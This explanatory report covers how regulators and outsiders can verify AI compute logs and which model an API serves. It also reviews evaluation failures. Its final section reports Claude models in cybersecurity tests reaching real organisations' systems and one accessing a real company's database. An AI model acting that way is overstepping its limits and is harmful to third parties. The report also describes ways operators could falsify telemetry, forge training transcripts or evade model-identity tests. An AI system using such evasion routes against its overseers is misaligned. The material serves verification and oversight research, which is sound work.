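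Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the regulator an advantage. For the same amount of text, training needs about three times as much computation as inference, because the backward pass takes twice as much as the forward pass. The regulator can use this difference only if it knows how much text the chips processed, and that number would normally come from the operator's log.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors customers who rent its chips, because the customers cannot change what the company reads. But an operator that owns the chips also controls the software that reports the readings and can falsify them. A better classifier would not solve this, because its input would still be false. Telemetry that the operator reports therefore cannot settle a dispute about whether the operator is cheating.

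Telemetry is more useful when the verifier can check it against a separate meter. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with readings from a metering plug at the wall. For ordinary work, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for every additional watt the chip reported. With some of the disguises, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI work and scientific computing. The plug measured this extra power, which the chip's telemetry did not include.

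### Shavit's scheme for checking training

A regulator can also test a log by repeating the work it describes. For training, this idea comes from "proof of learning", a method that researchers proposed in 2021 to let developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, turned it into a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs:

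1. At random moments, each chip's firmware, its built-in software, briefly pauses the work, copies the weights in the chip's memory and computes their hash. This hash serves as a fingerprint of the training run. The chip stores it where only the firmware can write, and the operator keeps the copy of the weights.
2. For every training run, the operator keeps a transcript. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights from different stages of the run. The regulator receives only hashes of these.
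3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read out the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the operator has to name the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. The regulator selects pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. The result should be close to the second checkpoint. This takes place in a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside.
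6. Programs in the same cluster check whether the run obeyed the rules, for example a limit on computing. The regulator never sees the data or the weights.

The scheme works because the data and settings almost exactly determine the weights. An operator would struggle to find a different, innocent training run that produces the same billions of weights.

Shavit assumes that a chip takes a fingerprint once every ten days on average. The chance that it takes at least one in 30 days is then 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%. Suppose that an illegal run keeps 4,030 of an operator's 100,000 chips busy for a year. A chip picked at random has a chance of 0.0403 × 0.95 ≈ 3.8% of holding a fingerprint of this run. For a nine-in-ten chance of finding one, inspectors have to examine

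ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.038) ≈ 60

chips over the year. Smaller runs need far more inspections:

| Limit on training computing (operations) | H100s needed to do that much in a year | Inspections per year for an owner of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (the size of GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 |

These numbers guarantee detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint from before a run passes the limit does not show a violation. They also depend on chips running at full speed and on step 5 working.

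Step 5 is the weakest part of the scheme. Small numerical differences prevent repeated training from ever giving exactly the same weights, so the regulator has to accept a result that is only close. Other researchers have constructed false transcripts that the original method accepts. The regulator would also face a stronger opponent than that method was designed for, because the operator knows the true transcript and might use more computation to make a false one than the training itself took. Shavit left this problem open, but suggested that operators hash their data and settings before a run starts and that regulators keep some of their tests secret. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data made to deceive such a test as an open problem.

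Much of the necessary hardware is missing too. Scher and Thiergart call for mutually trusted computing facilities but describe them as "a tall order". They also discuss adding a secure processor to each existing AI chip. The processor could save the fingerprints and sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years. This retrofit would address a gap in Shavit's scheme, which cannot cover older chips that lack the necessary security features.

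### Rerunning logged answers

Researchers have made more progress with inference. The operator logs each question and answer, and the verifier runs a random sample of them through its own trusted copy of the model. This takes much less computing than producing the answers did, because a model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time but can process a finished answer in a single pass. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), this is often three to five times faster than generation.

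The results still do not match exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, since each sum is rounded down, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the model of chip, the software and how many other questions they are handling. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers put the same question to the same AI model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

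Services usually add deliberate randomness as well. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. If the operator logs the seed, the verifier can add the same random numbers. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the verifier's choice then matched more than 98 percent of tokens.

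They measure each mismatch by its size:

score = verifier's total for its own choice − verifier's total for the logged token.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 12.31 for "cat" and 12.30 for "dog", and the logged token is "dog". The score is the difference, 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the total for "dog" were only 8, the score would be 4.31, which rounding would be very unlikely to explain. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

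Karvonen and colleagues tried the seeded test on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished almost perfectly between the original model and a version whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because an altered model often chooses the same tokens as the original. The accuracy of a simpler test that did not use the seed fell almost to chance when the provider adapted to it, while the seeded test remained accurate.

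The main difficulty is deciding which differences have honest causes. For the largest of the three models, the smallest deliberate changes were hard to detect if the verifier had to accept honest results from several kinds of chip. They were detectable when both sides used the same chips and software. One honest software package differed from the others about as much as one of the deliberate changes did. A regulator would therefore have to specify which software and number formats it accepts, as well as which model.

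The verifier needs far fewer tokens if the operator also logs some of the model's internal values. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier computes the same values and counts how many differ in rough size. In honest tests with different chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 differed, compared with at least 67 after a change to the model's hidden instructions. A threshold of 38 produced no false alarms and no missed changes. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at these error statistics, so new conditions might produce some errors. They also warn that slight retraining of a model is much harder to detect.

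A variant by Karvonen and colleagues detected the 4-bit model from two tokens. Internal values show that the right model processed the text, but the verifier needs the seed to establish that the model also wrote it.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger evidence in principle. They let the operator show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the weights, and the verifier does not have to repeat the work. Generating them is still too slow to be practical. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system would take about 23 days to generate a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model.

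*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to check answers that untrusted computers generated for training a model. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generation. Contributors received rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work, and did not know in advance which answers would be checked.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies recomputation to a different problem, detecting an intruder who controls an AI company's servers and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. A separate computer logs every question, answer and seed, and an isolated server reruns a random selection. The seed leaves few plausible choices for each token, which limits how much data an answer can hide. For a model with 30 billion parameters, an intruder could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity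 without being detected, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200.

The false-alarm rate in this study is unclear. It is given as below 10⁻² (1 percent) in the abstract but as 10⁻² percent in the introduction. Per million honest tokens, the first figure would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would mean 100.

The study also assumes that the log is complete and tamper-evident. This is plausible when a company suspects an intruder, because the company can keep the log on a machine the intruder does not control. A regulator that suspects the company would first have to install a machine that the company does not control.

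### How many entries to check

Suppose that 1 percent of the entries in a log are false and that the regulator checks 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%, so it finds at least one false entry with a probability of about 95 percent. The size of the log hardly matters, and 300 checks work about as well for a billion entries as for a million. What matters is the share of false entries:

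| Share of entries that are false | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that a check always recognises a false entry. If checks recognised only half of the false entries, the regulator would need about 600 checks to get the same 95 percent. Rinberg and colleagues expect each message to provide little evidence, so they calculate how large a sample must be to contain 1,000 manipulated messages. In their example, a service sends a terabyte of text per day in messages of 2 kilobytes, or about 500 million messages. If 1 percent were manipulated, a random sample of about 100,000 messages, or one in 5,000 of the day's total, would contain roughly 1,000 manipulated ones.

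False alarms add up over repeated checks, as they do over a day of power readings. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, an accurate log has a 95 percent chance of causing at least one alarm in 300 checks. At a rate of 0.01 percent, the chance falls to 3 percent. The regulator could get closer to the lower rate by checking longer answers and by repeating doubtful cases on the same type of chip the operator used.

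The operator must hand over the hashes before the regulator draws the sample, and must not be able to predict or influence the selection. A month of training might be a single entry among a billion short answers, so a random sample of entries would almost certainly miss it. It would be better for the regulator to pick random chips and times and check the entry that accounts for each. If a false entry covers 1 percent of all chip-hours, 300 such checks again have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

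### Attestation and secure enclaves

Attestation could make the operator's records more trustworthy. When a machine starts, it computes the hash of each piece of software before running it, and a chip signs these hashes with a secret key. The verifier compares them with the hashes of software it has approved. A secure enclave also isolates a program and its data, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change them while the program runs. Nvidia offers this on its AI chips as Confidential Computing.

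If attestation works, the verifier knows that a genuine chip has loaded a particular program. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this to show that an operator serves customers the same model it submits for safety tests, without revealing the weights. Attestation could also protect telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier would need readings the operator cannot alter, a signed connection to the verifier and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version.

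A signed hash does not show that the approved program is free of mistakes, so someone still has to examine its code. It also provides no evidence about chips outside the scheme.

The greater problem, as with location checks, is that the signature is worthless if the operator can extract the key or interfere with the chip. Security researchers have repeatedly published flaws in commercial enclaves, some of which exposed secret keys. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws with new software, but others are in the hardware or depend on physical access. According to Shavit, hardware specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. Unlike an intruder on the internet, an operator under inspection has that access, possibly for years.

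Attestation should still make cheating harder for a company that lacks the skills of a state, and most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are difficult to hide from an inspector. Shavit therefore combines attestation with inspections of a random sample of chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a powerful state. Baker and colleagues add that the verifier may not trust the chip's manufacturer either. They propose openly published security designs and scans of finished chips to check that the hardware matches the design, but neither is ready for use.

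### Network taps and missing entries

The operator could leave a training run out of the log even if every entry in it were true. A network tap, a device that copies the data passing through the cables between chips, could reveal the missing run. If the tap records the heavy traffic of a large training run when the log shows no job that would need it, an entry is probably missing or false. The verifier could also rerun a logged job on trusted chips and compare its traffic with what the tap recorded.

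Baker and colleagues propose taps that both sides have examined, so that the operator can be confident they do not leak secrets and the verifier can be confident they do not omit anything. Taps could be added to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. The hardest part is analysing the traffic, and nobody has yet shown how to conclude from it that a cluster did the declared work and nothing else. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around both this approach and on-chip security features until there is much more research. Taps also cannot record work that stays within one chip or traffic on cables the verifier does not know about.

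Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead of interpreting it. The chips in each group of, for example, 128 would have fast connections to one another, but the group would have only a very slow connection to the outside. Inference would still work, because text takes up little space. If a group produced 100,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes each, it would need only 0.4 megabytes per second. In ordinary training, the groups would have to exchange corrections to the weights at every step. For a model with 70 billion weights and 2 bytes per correction, each exchange would be 140 gigabytes and take four days at this speed. Compression and new training methods could narrow the gap between inference and training, but it is wide enough to leave some margin. The verifier would need access to the building to check the connections, but would not have to see the operator's code.

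A verifier can also look for missing work by adding up the chip-hours in the log. The regulator's 50,000 chips provide 1.2 million chip-hours a day. If the verified entries account for nearly all of them, little is left for a secret training run. But the verifier has to estimate how long each job should have taken, and Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the problems that still need research. An error of 10 percent would leave 120,000 chip-hours a day unexplained, enough to run 5,000 chips around the clock.

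## Testing which model an API serves

Most outsiders have no logs to check and see only the text that an API (application programming interface) returns from its public endpoint. They can use that text to test which model customers get, the last of the regulator's five questions. A provider can save money by running a smaller model, or a compressed version of the promised one, while charging the full price.

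Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same prompt can lead to many different answers. Let P be the distribution of answers that the promised model would give, and Q the distribution from which the endpoint really draws. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a choice between two hypotheses:

- P(answer | prompt) = Q(answer | prompt) for every test prompt, as it should be if the provider keeps its promise.
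- P and Q differ for at least one test prompt.

The user doesn't know the distribution of answers from either the promised model or the model being served, and has only samples from each. One answer can't prove which model wrote it, because the promised model has some chance of producing almost any fluent text that a substitute writes. Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10²⁵⁵ different 50-token answers.

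Asking a model its name doesn't reliably show which model it is. A provider can put the promised name into the system prompt, a hidden instruction that comes before the customer's question. Even without such an instruction, a model may give the wrong name because its training text contains conversations with other models.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues therefore compare many answers from the endpoint with many from a trusted copy of the model. A small example shows how this works. The prompt is "Continue: the sea was", and each side answers four times:

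| Trusted copy | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| calm and blue | calm but grey |
| calm and grey | calm but wild |
| cold and grey | rough but grey |
| cold and blue | rough but wild |

The test counts the words that two answers have in common at the same position. Two answers from the trusted copy share 1.67 words on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint. An answer from the copy and one from the endpoint share only 0.5. The distance between the two sets is

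1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.5 ≈ 2.33.

If both sets came from the same model, it would not matter which answer belonged to which set. The verifier can therefore divide the eight answers into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways and measure the distance each time. Only the original division, and the same division with the groups swapped, give a distance as large as 2.33, so the chance of such a result with identical models is 2 in 70, or about 3 percent. This is below the allowed false-alarm rate of 5 percent, so the endpoint fails the test.

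In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The median detection rate was 77.4 percent for models that they had compressed, by rounding the weights to fewer bits, or watermarked, by hiding a statistical pattern in the text. The test rarely detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected nearly every swap for an entirely different model, but it detected some swaps within the Llama family, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for the 70-billion one, only about three-quarters of the time.

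They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per test. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so anyone with enough hardware can run a trusted copy. Eleven endpoints differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, including all four at Perplexity and three at Amazon Bedrock. The endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

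The result is now two years old, and the eleven providers had not necessarily swapped the model. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference answers. When the prompt asked for the rest of a book title, all three printed samples named the same publisher and year. A lower temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens, would reduce variation in this way, although Gao and colleagues had requested the same temperature everywhere. The distance between Perplexity's Llama 3 and Meta's was about as large as that between Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. A verifier therefore can't infer from a large distance that a provider serves another model.

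### Compressed models, mixed traffic and token probabilities

A provider can also send only a share ρ of requests to a substitute model. The distance in Gao and colleagues' test then shrinks to ρ² times its value for complete replacement. If the provider replaces 10 percent of the answers, the distance is a hundredth of that value, and noise can easily hide it.

In 2025, Cai and colleagues examined compressed models and randomly mixed traffic. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that Cai and colleagues regarded low rates of model replacement as a reason to fall back on trusted hardware. That would mean attestation, which needs the provider's cooperation.

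Token probabilities make small changes much easier to detect. Some APIs return them with the text, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If compressing the model raises a word's probability from 41 to 43 percent, a verifier who sees only text needs roughly 10,000 answers from each version to detect the change reliably. With probabilities, a few answers may be enough, since the provider's computers add only slight rounding noise to them.

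In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured this advantage on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They deleted more and more of the weights and noted when each method began to detect the damage reliably. A test that used the probabilities of a single token detected it once one weight in 1,024 was deleted, while the text test by Gao and colleagues detected it only once half the weights were deleted.

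Few providers return token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach did so. A dishonest provider could also return false probabilities, so a verifier can't treat them as independent measurements.

### API-TAIL and the problem of honest settings

Honest providers also run the same model with different settings. Each chooses a temperature and may exclude the least likely tokens, penalise words an answer has already used, or add a system prompt. Providers usually don't document these choices, and each choice changes Q. A verifier will accuse honest providers if it compares every endpoint with one standard setting, but it may miss real substitution if it tolerates every plausible setting.

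Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackle this trade-off with a method published in October 2026. It relies on the fact that a setting shifts all the answers a little, whereas a substitute that serves some of the requests adds a few answers that look very odd for the promised model. The verifier needs the promised model's weights and proceeds in three steps:

1. It runs the promised model over each answer and calculates how surprising the tokens were, given the probabilities that the model assigned to them. The score is the total surprise minus the expected total, divided by the standard deviation. A typical answer scores about 0.
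2. It looks for the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero, and uses the scores at that temperature. This absorbs most of the shift that an honest setting causes.
3. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. To find out how many are too many, it applies the same steps to its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 honest settings. For each setting it notes the count that honest batches exceed at most 5 percent of the time, and it uses the highest of these counts as the threshold.

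An artificial example shows why the second step matters. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the promised model writes "and" with a probability of 90 percent and "but" with a probability of 10 percent at each of 30 positions. Its answers contain three "but"s on average, with a standard deviation of 1.64. A substitute model's answer with six "but"s would score (6 − 3) ÷ 1.64 ≈ 1.8 and pass. But if the provider runs the promised model at a temperature of 0.5, the odds of "and" over "but" rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and its answers contain only 0.37 "but"s on average. When the score is calculated for that temperature, the same substitute answer scores above 9 and fails.

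Mei and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which many companies serve through OpenRouter. They collected 143,955 responses for about $30. Some requests were short and had fixed settings, while others resembled an ordinary customer's, with the provider's default settings and room for longer answers. In tests of 200 requests each on 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent, and well below 1 percent for most endpoints.

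To measure detection, they mixed real answers from substitutes with answers from their own copy of the promised model. With 10 percent of the answers replaced, the detection rate was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, promised model and type of request. All three exceptions involved the previous release of the same Qwen model. The table gives some of the results for 200 requests:

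| Promised model and substitute | Requests | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, replaced by Gemma-4-26B-A4B | short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its previous release, from an outside provider | short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| The same | ordinary | 19% | 69% | 98% |
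| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its previous release, from the developer | ordinary | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows cover the same substitute from two different hosts, so detection also depends on how the provider serves the substitute. For the last row, doubling the number of requests to 400 still left the detection rate at no more than 7 percent.

Calibration has to include the settings that honest providers use. When Mei and colleagues left out penalties for repeated words, the method flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27 percent of tests with short requests. A verifier that doesn't know about a common setting could make the same mistake.

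The low false-alarm rates also apply only to endpoints that Mei and colleagues call plain. They set aside ten others that used 4-bit weights, documented their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The method flagged one endpoint with its own system prompt in 79 percent of tests with short requests and 99 percent with ordinary ones. Whether those flags are false alarms depends on what the provider promised. Endpoints with 4-bit weights almost always passed on short requests, partly because the calibration treats some compressed versions as honest, so a regulator who wanted to forbid compression would need a different test.

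Two older methods did worse in this comparison. One is the test by Gao and colleagues. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, checks where each answer ranks among answers from a local copy of the model. With the same honest settings and 10 percent replacement, neither method detected anything in 200 short requests. However, Mei and colleagues had to adapt both methods, and they gave the Gao test only two answers per prompt. In a separate check with ten answers per prompt, closer to its original design, the Gao test still detected neither of two substitutes for Qwen, even at 25 percent replacement.

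### IRIS and the number of queries

Zhang, Zhang and Qin published another method, IRIS, in July 2026. It needs only an endpoint that the verifier trusts to serve the promised model, not the model's weights. IRIS relies on language models being bad at inventing random numbers. When a prompt asks for eight random digits, each model favours certain digits and sequences. The verifier collects such strings from the trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to tell the models apart by 179 features of the strings, such as how often each symbol occurs.

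The verifier then uses these samples to decide how many queries to send to the suspect endpoint. Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute and q the share of the substitute's answers that the classifier recognises. If honest answers almost never look like the substitute's, the calculation is the same as for finding false entries in a log, and a 95 percent detection rate requires about

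m = 3 ÷ (εq)

queries. With q = 80 percent, that is 38 queries if the provider replaces 10 percent of the answers and 75 if it replaces 5 percent. Halving the share doubles the work. If the substitute's answers merely shift the average a little, halving the share quadruples it, and small shares quickly become too expensive to test.

For pairs of commercial models, Zhang, Zhang and Qin found a pattern close to the cheaper case:

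| Share of answers replaced | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 64 |
| 10% | about 32 |
| 20% | about 16 |
| 40% | about 8 |

With these numbers, a batch from a cheating endpoint looks more suspicious than an honest batch 95 percent of the time for the median pair of models. Comparing two batches this way is easier than raising an alarm at a fixed false-alarm rate. In a simulated complete audit with 80 queries, IRIS detected 30 percent replacement in 85 percent of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent. The 85 percent excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, mostly close relatives or models with no distinctive way of inventing random strings. Even if IRIS missed every replacement in those pairs, its overall detection rate would be about 68 percent.

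IRIS can also estimate the share of traffic the provider diverted to a substitute model, typically to within 4 percentage points, and identify the substitute if the verifier collected samples from it beforehand. API-TAIL can only detect that a substitution occurred. But a provider might recognise IRIS's requests for random digits and send them to the promised model. API-TAIL's prompts are harder to recognise as tests because they are ordinary questions, programming tasks and mathematics.

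IRIS can be too sensitive. In one test, it distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to real differences in compression and software. But a verifier that used one of these providers as its trusted reference could flag nearly all the others, even if each served some version of the right model.

### Resold access to closed models

Some of the clearest signs of substitution come from resellers. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic restrict access in some countries, and their prices are too high for many researchers. People without official access can turn to shadow APIs, which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of these services by searching the code that accompanies scientific papers. The code of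 187 papers used one of them, and peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers.

They examined three of the services, each offering the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent each endpoint questions designed to distinguish models, then compared the answers with a library of fingerprints, which are patterns typical of each known model's answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the promised model. At three others, the closest match was the promised model, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official API. Two services sold what they said was access to GPT-5, but the answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

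Not all 11 endpoints appear to have served a cheaper model. At four of them, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the promised one, for example GPT-5 where the service sold GPT-5-mini. A provider trying to save money would be unlikely to do that. The service may have mixed up its models, or the fingerprint may be wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six endpoints they had set up themselves. It was right 96 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. If that rate carried over, we would expect less than one false alarm among the 24 endpoints. However, the test covered only three promised models and three kinds of substitution, and real services use settings that it did not include.

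An endpoint can pass the fingerprint test and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37 percent through each of the three shadow APIs, even though the fingerprint matched at all three. At one service, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points lower than the official version on a mathematics test, yet its answers passed both the fingerprint test and the two-sample test by Gao and colleagues. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Such a gap might come from answers being cut off too early, different reasoning settings, or a substitute model that resembles the original. The customer gets worse answers in any of these cases, so a verifier should measure performance as well as identity.

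The results may not apply to the other 14 services, because Zhang, Jiang and colleagues chose the three partly for their popularity. The results also cover only one period, and a service could change its source at any time. Four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

A provider that wants to pass such tests can also train a cheap model to imitate the fingerprint of an expensive one.

### When there is no trusted copy

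All the tests so far compare an endpoint with something the verifier already trusts. This can be a copy of the published weights for an open model, or the developer's official API for resold access to a closed one. But nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model to test the official API against, so outsiders couldn't use these tests to check whether OpenAI or Anthropic was serving some customers a compressed version.

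This is a serious limitation for the regulator, because the largest developers mostly keep their weights secret and serve the models themselves. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the two-sample and rank-based tests check only whether the answers are statistically consistent with a reference. Rerunning logged answers would be stricter, but the company would have to provide the logs and a protected copy of the model.

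Without that cooperation, a regulator can still compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues suggested using an earlier sample from the same API as P. The regulator can then test whether the model has changed without knowing what it originally was.

Chauvin and colleagues made such monitoring cheap. Their program sends the single letter "x" to an endpoint and requests one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. It repeats this and calculates

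S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|.

As in the example about the sea, the program shuffles the old and new responses to see how often chance alone produces a value of S this large. In tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the two-sample text test.

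Chauvin and colleagues used it to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Across 147 endpoints from six of the providers, they found 36 likely changes in a combined 31 years of monitoring, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 0.8 at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. The method can't tell a new model from new chips, different software or an altered system prompt. A change may also be a fault the provider would like to fix, as with Anthropic's serving faults in 2025. An alarm is therefore a good reason to ask the provider what changed. A regulator could require providers to announce changes in advance so that only unannounced ones need investigating.

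Most endpoints return no probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only text. The method first searches for prompts after which two tokens are tied as the most likely next token. At a low temperature, even a tiny change in the model upsets the tie. For example, if one token's score rises by 0.02 at a temperature of 0.01, the odds between the two go from even to e² to 1, or about 7 to 1, which a few dozen one-token answers would reveal. The paper describes a trial on 131 commercial endpoints from 34 providers. It reports that the method detects changes about as well as methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the best text-only alternatives.

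Monitoring can't detect a substitution made before the first measurement. A regulator should therefore take its first sample during the safety evaluation, from the endpoint that customers use. If the provider supplies a special version for the evaluation, as Meta did with Llama 4 for a public ranking, the customers' endpoint could remain stable without ever having served the evaluated model.

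## Cases in which the tested system was not what evaluators assumed

An evaluator can run a sound test correctly and still get a wrong result if the system tested is not the one the evaluator assumed. Several such cases became public in 2025 and 2026. In most of them the developer was not trying to deceive anyone, so they show how an evaluation can fail even when the operator cooperates.

### The wrong version of Llama 4

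Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model, on 5 April 2025. The announcement cited a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second in the ranking, and readers assumed that the ranked model was the one they could download.

LMArena had ranked Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a variant that Meta had tuned for conversation, rather than the version it released for download. Meta had partly disclosed this by mentioning an "experimental chat version" in its announcement. Within about a day, researchers also noticed that the model on LMArena wrote long replies full of emojis, unlike the downloadable one. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and it added the released version to the ranking. By 11 April that version was in 32nd place,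 as TechCrunch reported at the time.

A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users reported to hosting companies that had not finished setting up the models.

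The fall from 2nd to 32nd place mostly reflects how much voters liked the chattier style, and is weak evidence about other abilities, such as programming. The error was unusually easy to find because anyone could download the weights and compare, and the statistical tests of model identity described earlier would probably have detected the difference too. If Meta had kept the weights secret, outsiders would have had little evidence except three words in the announcement.

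### The right model, served badly

Al-Dahle's explanation was at least plausible, because the same weights can give noticeably worse answers if something goes wrong in the software around them. This happened to Anthropic in August and September 2025. Customers who paid for one of its Claude models assumed they were getting the model Anthropic had tested. The weights were the right ones, but three overlapping bugs made some of the answers worse.

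Anthropic described three bugs in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). Starting on 5 August, the first sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token.

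User complaints revealed the problem. Anthropic began investigating in late August and deployed a fix for the first bug on 4 September, a month after it had appeared.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the bugs partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Misrouting 0.8 percent of requests could lower a benchmark score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted request failed, and a drop that small is hard to distinguish from noise. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. Because the bugs caused different symptoms on different types of chip, the complaints did not point to one cause.

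The first bug also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. After a request went to the wrong server, follow-up questions tended to go there too, so some users got one bad answer after another while most noticed nothing. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. An evaluator who sent all the test questions in one conversation could have found either a badly degraded model or an unaffected one. The servers held the right weights throughout, so verifying the weights would not have revealed the bug.

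### Test environments that were open to the internet

Developers test how well a new model can break into computers before they decide which safeguards it needs. In a common test, the model has to retrieve secret information from a simulated network. Developers switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so the environment has to be closed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that some of the test environments, which an outside firm, Irregular, had built, had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Both companies believed that the machines were offline, and Anthropic told the models so in the prompt. In six test runs, Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations and carried on with the exercise. In the most serious case, a model gained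 access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Anthropic started looking for such cases only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic began to review 141,006 past runs in which a model could have had internet access, and within a day it had found all three cases. None had triggered an alarm, and the earliest dated from April, so the error had gone unnoticed for about three months. The company was able to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had detected the intrusion.

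The review itself rested on the wrong assumption that a search had found all the relevant transcripts, which record what a model did and its written reasoning. Anthropic had used AI agents for the search, and they missed some. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

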